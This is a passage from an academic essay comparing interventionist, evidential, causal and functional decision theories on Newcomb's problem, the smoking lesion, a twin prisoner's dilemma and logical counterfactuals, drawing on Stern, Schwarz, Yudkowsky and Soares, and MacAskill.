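The smoking case is harder for GIDT. An agent who knows that Fisher's hypothesis is true can hardly be certain that the gene has no influence on her intention, and to the extent that she suspects it does, the correlation with cancer counts against smoking. Suppose that the gene works through her intention if she is not intervening. On the illustrative figures from the earlier smoking example, smoking is then worth −4 if she is intervening and −17.5 if she isn't, while abstaining is worth −14 and −7.6 respectively.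 Under GIDT, she should therefore smoke only if she is at least about 50% confident that she is intervening. Nearly all philosophers think that she should smoke regardless, including many evidential decision theorists, who rely on the tickle defence.

Stern explains the intuition away by suggesting that people may assume by default that they are intervening. In Egan's case, even someone who makes that assumption has to ask how likely she is to be a psychopath, because pressing the button is a good idea only if she isn't one. That question leads her to notice what her intention to press would reveal about her. A smoker who makes the same assumption never has to ask about her genes, because smoking is then better with or without the gene, so she never notices that she might not be intervening.

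This is a conjecture about psychology, and Stern offers no experiments to support it, but it does yield a prediction. If smoking were preferable to abstaining only for people who would not get cancer, Fisher's case would have the structure of Egan's, and Stern expects that for some values of the outcomes philosophers would think it irrational to smoke. Others would instead give up the intuition that it is irrational to press Egan's button. Arif Ahmed, for example, has argued that the agent has reason to press it.

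### Does causal decision theory need interventions?

Schwarz raised related doubts in a blog post about the 2017 paper. One is that interventions may be unavailable. Suppose the agent's dispositions fully determine her choice, and the predictor errs only because the evidence about those dispositions is imperfect. Then her act has no outside cause, as with Stern's air-pressure predictor. Schwarz holds that she still has a real choice. Robots presumably lack libertarian freedom, yet they face decisions, and many people study decision theory to program them.

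Schwarz also points out that an intervention in the technical sense need not be something the agent does. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles could make her take one box independently of her dispositions. They would count as an intervention, but she cannot control them, so it would be absurd to evaluate one-boxing by supposing that they occur. This objection is stronger against a rule stated purely in terms of do(A = a) than against GIDT, which evaluates the agent's intention rather than an arbitrary outside cause of her act.

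Schwarz's most far-reaching objection is that interventions are redundant. Lewis's formula already supports two-boxing without them, because it separates two dependency hypotheses, one on which the opaque box is empty and one on which it holds $1 million. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under each hypothesis, even for an agent who conditions on the ordinary act. Schwarz suggested that Stern could drop interventions and treat the two hypotheses as causal hypotheses with the same graph but different chances.

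Stern persuaded Schwarz to drop this suggestion. In a second post, *IDT again*, Schwarz explains that it conflicts with the Minimality Condition, which forbids any arrow that could be removed from a graph without violating the Markov condition. If the box is certain to be empty, its contents do not vary with the prediction, so the arrow from prediction to contents is superfluous. One could insist that the contents still depend on the prediction somehow, but then the agent's choice is likely to become evidence about the contents again. Preventing that would require building causal direction into the conditional probabilities themselves, which orthodox causal models do not do.

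Stern makes a similar point in *The Chances of Choices*. Lewis held that past events have a chance of either 0 or 1. The chances in a causal graph cannot work like that, because a variable with a settled value is correlated with nothing. The graph could then not represent how past events influence later ones.

So a user of orthodox causal graphs has to represent Newcomb's problem with a single hypothesis, at least if she knows the predictor's success rate. What IDT recommends then depends on whether her decision is an intervention. Schwarz thinks it can hardly be one, since she should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. He concludes that even IDT recommends acting on a merely evidential correlation here, and wonders how much it improves on Meek and Glymour's proposal.

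In his follow-up, Stern agrees with much of this diagnosis but treats one-boxing as the right answer for such an agent. For a committed two-boxer, though, Schwarz has identified a real drawback of replacing Lewis's hypotheses with graphs. Lewis's complete hypotheses specified what was in the box, which was enough to secure two-boxing. The smaller hypotheses that made the theory usable leave the contents to chance, so two-boxing has to rest on the claim about interventions instead.

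### Choosing for one's intervening self

Stern later sets out how a two-boxer who wants to keep the graphs can still defend that claim. The two-boxer concedes that someone facing Newcomb's boxes should be confident that she is not intervening, but argues that only interventions are genuine choices and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, she should ignore the possibilities in which she is not intervening, however probable they are, and choose "only for your intervening self". In the remaining possibilities, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.

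The defence is consistent, but it has a strange consequence. The player who is 10% confident that she is intervening would have to ignore the 90% chance that she isn't, in which case taking both boxes costs her almost a million dollars. Stern argued against ignoring this kind of possibility in his dissertation. If Moriah thinks she may well be intervening, everyone should agree that she ought to deliberate, and it is hard to see how she could then justify ignoring the chance that she isn't, when that chance affects what will happen to her.

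In later work, Stern is more sympathetic to the restriction and develops it further with Chance Indifference, but does not claim that it is true. Schwarz's robot examples show how much the restriction would exclude. If a machine's program and inputs determine what it does, then it never makes a genuine choice on a graph that includes that program and those inputs, and the interventionist two-boxer has no advice for it.

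## How does it differ from functional decision theory?

The interventionist two-boxer has no advice for an agent whose program and inputs settle what she does. Functional decision theory (FDT) starts with such agents, and in *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat every decision-maker as one. They model an agent as computing a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and outputs an act. Under FDT, she should choose as if she were setting that output both in her own head and wherever anything else computes or predicts it.

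### Choosing the output of a function

FDT can differ from CDT when something besides the agent computes her decision function or contains a good model of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. If that sum had a different answer, both would show it, though neither calculator affects the other. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It includes causal dependence but not mere correlation. For example, if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

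The proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) wanted a single rule on which it is rational both to take one box and to smoke. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that nobody could consistently do both. Yudkowsky disagreed because of the commitments a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would make. Suppose she could bind herself, before the prediction, to take one box, and could also bind herself never to smoke. She would gladly make the first commitment, because it makes the predictor more likely to put the million in the box, but not the second, because it does nothing to prevent cancer. FDT is supposed to lead an agent to act as she would have committed herself to act, even if she made no commitment.

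In symbols, the rule is

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) V(o)

where F is the output of the agent's decision function on her present inputs and o ranges over outcomes. This is Pearl's rule with F in place of the act. FDT grew out of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which, as the 2009 blog post *Decision theory* explains, already put the output of an abstract computation into a causal graph and had the agent set it.

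### Four rules on one graph

Yudkowsky and Soares do not cite Stern, and the comparison between them has to be put together from their separate texts. One graph of Newcomb's problem is enough to show where the rules diverge:

P ← B → I → A

P → O ← A

B stands for the agent's earlier state of mind, I for her intention, A for her act, P for the prediction and O for the money. The predictor is right 95% of the time, whichever option people choose, and the act always matches the intention.

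EDT conditions on A, which is evidence about B and therefore about P. IDT sets A from outside and cuts the arrow from I to A, so the probability of the million stays at a fixed q whatever the agent does. GIDT conditions on I and keeps the arrow from B to I. If the agent also gives some credence to a graph without that arrow, on which her intention is an intervention, she uses IDT's figures for that graph and averages the results across the two graphs.

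FDT needs a different variable in place of B, the agent's predisposition. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a graph in which this variable, F, is the common cause of the act and the prediction. Setting F to "one box" fixes the act and gives a 95% chance of a matching prediction.

| | Operation | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | condition on A | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| IDT | set A | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
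| GIDT, if sure of this graph | condition on I | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| FDT | set F | $950,000 | $51,000 |

FDT's do-operator makes no difference in these calculations. Nothing in the graph causes F, so intervening on F cuts no arrows and gives the same figures as conditioning on it. FDT is distinctive in its choice of node and in which other things are taken to depend on that node.

### Smoking, and a game against a copy

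Fisher's gene does not compute or model anyone's decision function, so a follower of FDT draws no arrow from F to the gene. On the earlier figures, her chance of cancer is 0.14 whatever F is, so smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −14, as under IDT. GIDT favours smoking only if she is at least about 50% confident that she is intervening.

Deriving FDT's verdict is more complicated than this suggests, because the gene has to influence smoking somehow. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, it gives its carriers a taste for smoking. Carriers and non-carriers therefore feed different goals into the decision function, and the agent doesn't know which goals are hers. Setting the function's output for carriers changes what she does if she is a carrier, but not whether she is one. The expected utility of smoking therefore exceeds that of abstaining by the value of smoking times her probability of having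 the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that such ignorance of one's own desires is unrealistic, and recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

FDT's proponents prefer a blackmail case. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor writes that it has sent this letter only because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay it $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. Under FDT, the output of her decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites, so she refuses. GIDT would also recommend paying if she updates each hypothesis on the letter and thinks that the predictor has read the causes of her intention. Stern's remedy for exotic choices treats a known fact as if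 something outside the graph had set it. Applied here, it would remove the correlation between paying and having no termites, and so remove her reason to pay.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological copy of the agent in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. IDT recommends defecting, because it adds $1,000 whatever the copy does. FDT recommends cooperating, because the output of one decision function determines both choices, so the agent is comparing $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation with $1,000 from mutual defection.

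GIDT gives those same two figures if the agent is sure that her intention is not an intervention and comes entirely from the make-up she shares with the copy. Defecting gains her $1,000 if she is intervening and loses her $999,000 if she is not, so she should defect only if her credence that she is intervening exceeds 99.9%.

In this game GIDT and FDT agree for different reasons. Under GIDT, her intention is evidence of what the copy will do, because both intentions have a common cause. Under FDT, the two choices are outputs of one computation, and their history is irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who independently arrive at the same arithmetic, or the same decision theory, as humans. If the other player is such an alien, FDT still recommends cooperating. But nothing connects the two players on a graph of Stern's kind, so their choices are independent under every causal hypothesis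 and GIDT recommends defecting.

She may still be certain that the two choices will match, since she is unsure only whether their shared procedure leads to cooperation or defection. But Stern's formula is designed to ignore this correlation because it holds *between* hypotheses, like the one between rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. A defender of FDT has to explain why the correlation with the alien's choice should count when the one between rain and bad air does not.

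### Physical and logical causes

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put EDT, CDT and FDT into one graph language. A mechanised causal graph gives each ordinary variable a partner, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, R. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism behind the prediction depends on R. With U for utility and "obs" for whatever the agent has observed, the three theories maximize

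- EDT: E[U | D = d, obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

On this account, FDT departs from CDT in two ways. First, the agent chooses a single rule covering every possible observation and does not condition on what she has actually observed, which MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness. Second, she uses a graph whose arrows represent logical as well as physical dependence. To separate the two changes, MacDermott and colleagues consider an updateless CDT, which makes only the first.

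| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version, the agent can see the million before she chooses. The predictor has put it there only if it expected her to take just one box on seeing it. GIDT would recommend taking both boxes, because once she has seen the money, her intention gives her no further evidence about whether it is there.

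The logical arrows matter in the last column, where physically changing one's own rule would leave the copy's rule unchanged. The 2009 post on timeless decision theory made the same distinction. An agent who imagines having different "innards" takes one box because the predictor scanned them, but she cooperates only if her innards physically influence the other player. A physical node upstream of both the act and the prediction is therefore enough for one-boxing, and a mathematical node is needed only in games like the one with the copy.

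One critic of updatelessness, the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a choice between two open boxes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because it predicted that you would take Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your decision function output Left, there would almost certainly be no bomb. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, replied that taking Left is the better policy by the odds stated in the problem, and that objecting after seeing the bomb is like a gambler complaining about a good bet that lost. This is a fair defence of the policy, but it gives someone who can see the bomb little reason to take Left, and neither IDT nor GIDT recommends doing so.

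### Can a mathematical fact sit in a causal graph?

FDT's node F does not fit the graphs that Stern uses. Each of his causal hypotheses includes a distribution of objective chances, but the output of a fixed function on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so the true output has chance 1 and any other has chance 0. The Minimality Condition therefore rules out arrows from F to the act and the prediction. Schwarz met the same obstacle when he treated the contents of the box as settled. It is also impossible to intervene on F, because nothing can cause a function to have a different output. The agent could use her own credences about F in place of chances, but the graph would then describe her uncertainty about mathematics as well as the causal structure of the world.

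Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but they have no comparable method for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT and are not sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that a full version of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would describe what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. They proceed without one because they think the dependencies in their examples are clear. MacDermott and colleagues add that a randomized trial could in principle supply CDT's probabilities, but nobody yet knows what experiment would reveal the effects of a logical intervention.

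Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that the gap is a mere technicality. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so by that standard, if the function had a different output, the opaque box would both contain a million and be empty. Schwarz also argues that an agent who stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out no longer has coherent probabilities. FDT also needs an account of whether a function that had a different output in this problem would have different outputs in others. Without one, it might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

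Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. But those mathematicians are reasoning under uncertainty, and FDT also requires an agent who already knows her output to ask what would follow from a different one. Demski thinks that recent methods for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims partly answer the worry about coherence, and he cites toy models in which an agent's possible worlds come from what it can prove. He still considers defining logical counterfactuals a serious difficulty.

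FDT's defenders also answer that CDT has the same problem. A deterministic agent can take only one act, so a causal decision theorist who imagines her taking another is also imagining something impossible. A June 2026 critique, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, replies that CDT holds fixed which things causally depend on the act, but not the initial conditions. A causal decision theorist therefore never has to consider a case in which those conditions determine one act and the agent performs another. Causal graphs avoid that case differently. Setting A leaves earlier variables as they were but removes the mechanism by which they would have determined the act, which is coherent to suppose even if that mechanism was deterministic.

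Schwarz suggests the easier supposition that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." This is an ordinary fact about a person, and it could take B's place in Stern's graph. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a similar variable for the decision theory an agent follows. Education or public policy could set this variable, and Sjölander compares theories by asking how a population would fare if everyone had to follow the same one. Using a physical variable like this loses some of what FDT was meant to provide, because changing one player's character doesn't change the copy. Changing the whole population would change the copy too, but no single player can do that by choosing.

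### Which function is the agent computing?

Even with a theory of logical counterfactuals, a follower of FDT would have to know which things in the world compute her function. MacAskill denies that there is always a fact about this. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign means there what it means here, but the same sums as ours if the convention is reversed, and the physical process is the same either way. Demski concedes that this is a big challenge, but thinks that anyone who explains consciousness in terms of computation needs such facts anyway.

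Most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their decision function. MacAskill's predictor might rely on whether someone is Scottish or English, or on how they have acted before. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT recommends taking both boxes against a predictor who looks only at eye colour. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. He also imagines a series of predictors, each slightly simpler than the last, ending with something as mindless as Fisher's gene. Somewhere in the series FDT's advice must switch from one box to two, although neighbouring cases hardly differ. Demski answers that any theory that maximizes expected value has such switching points, since a tiny change can make a different option the best. At an ordinary switching point the two options are almost equally good, but here the switch could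 change the expected value of taking one box by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

GIDT has no such jump, because its user doesn't need to know whether the predictor is computing anything. She asks only whether whatever the predictor detects also influences her intention. She likewise asks whether the gene influences her intention, which is why she may have to give up smoking.
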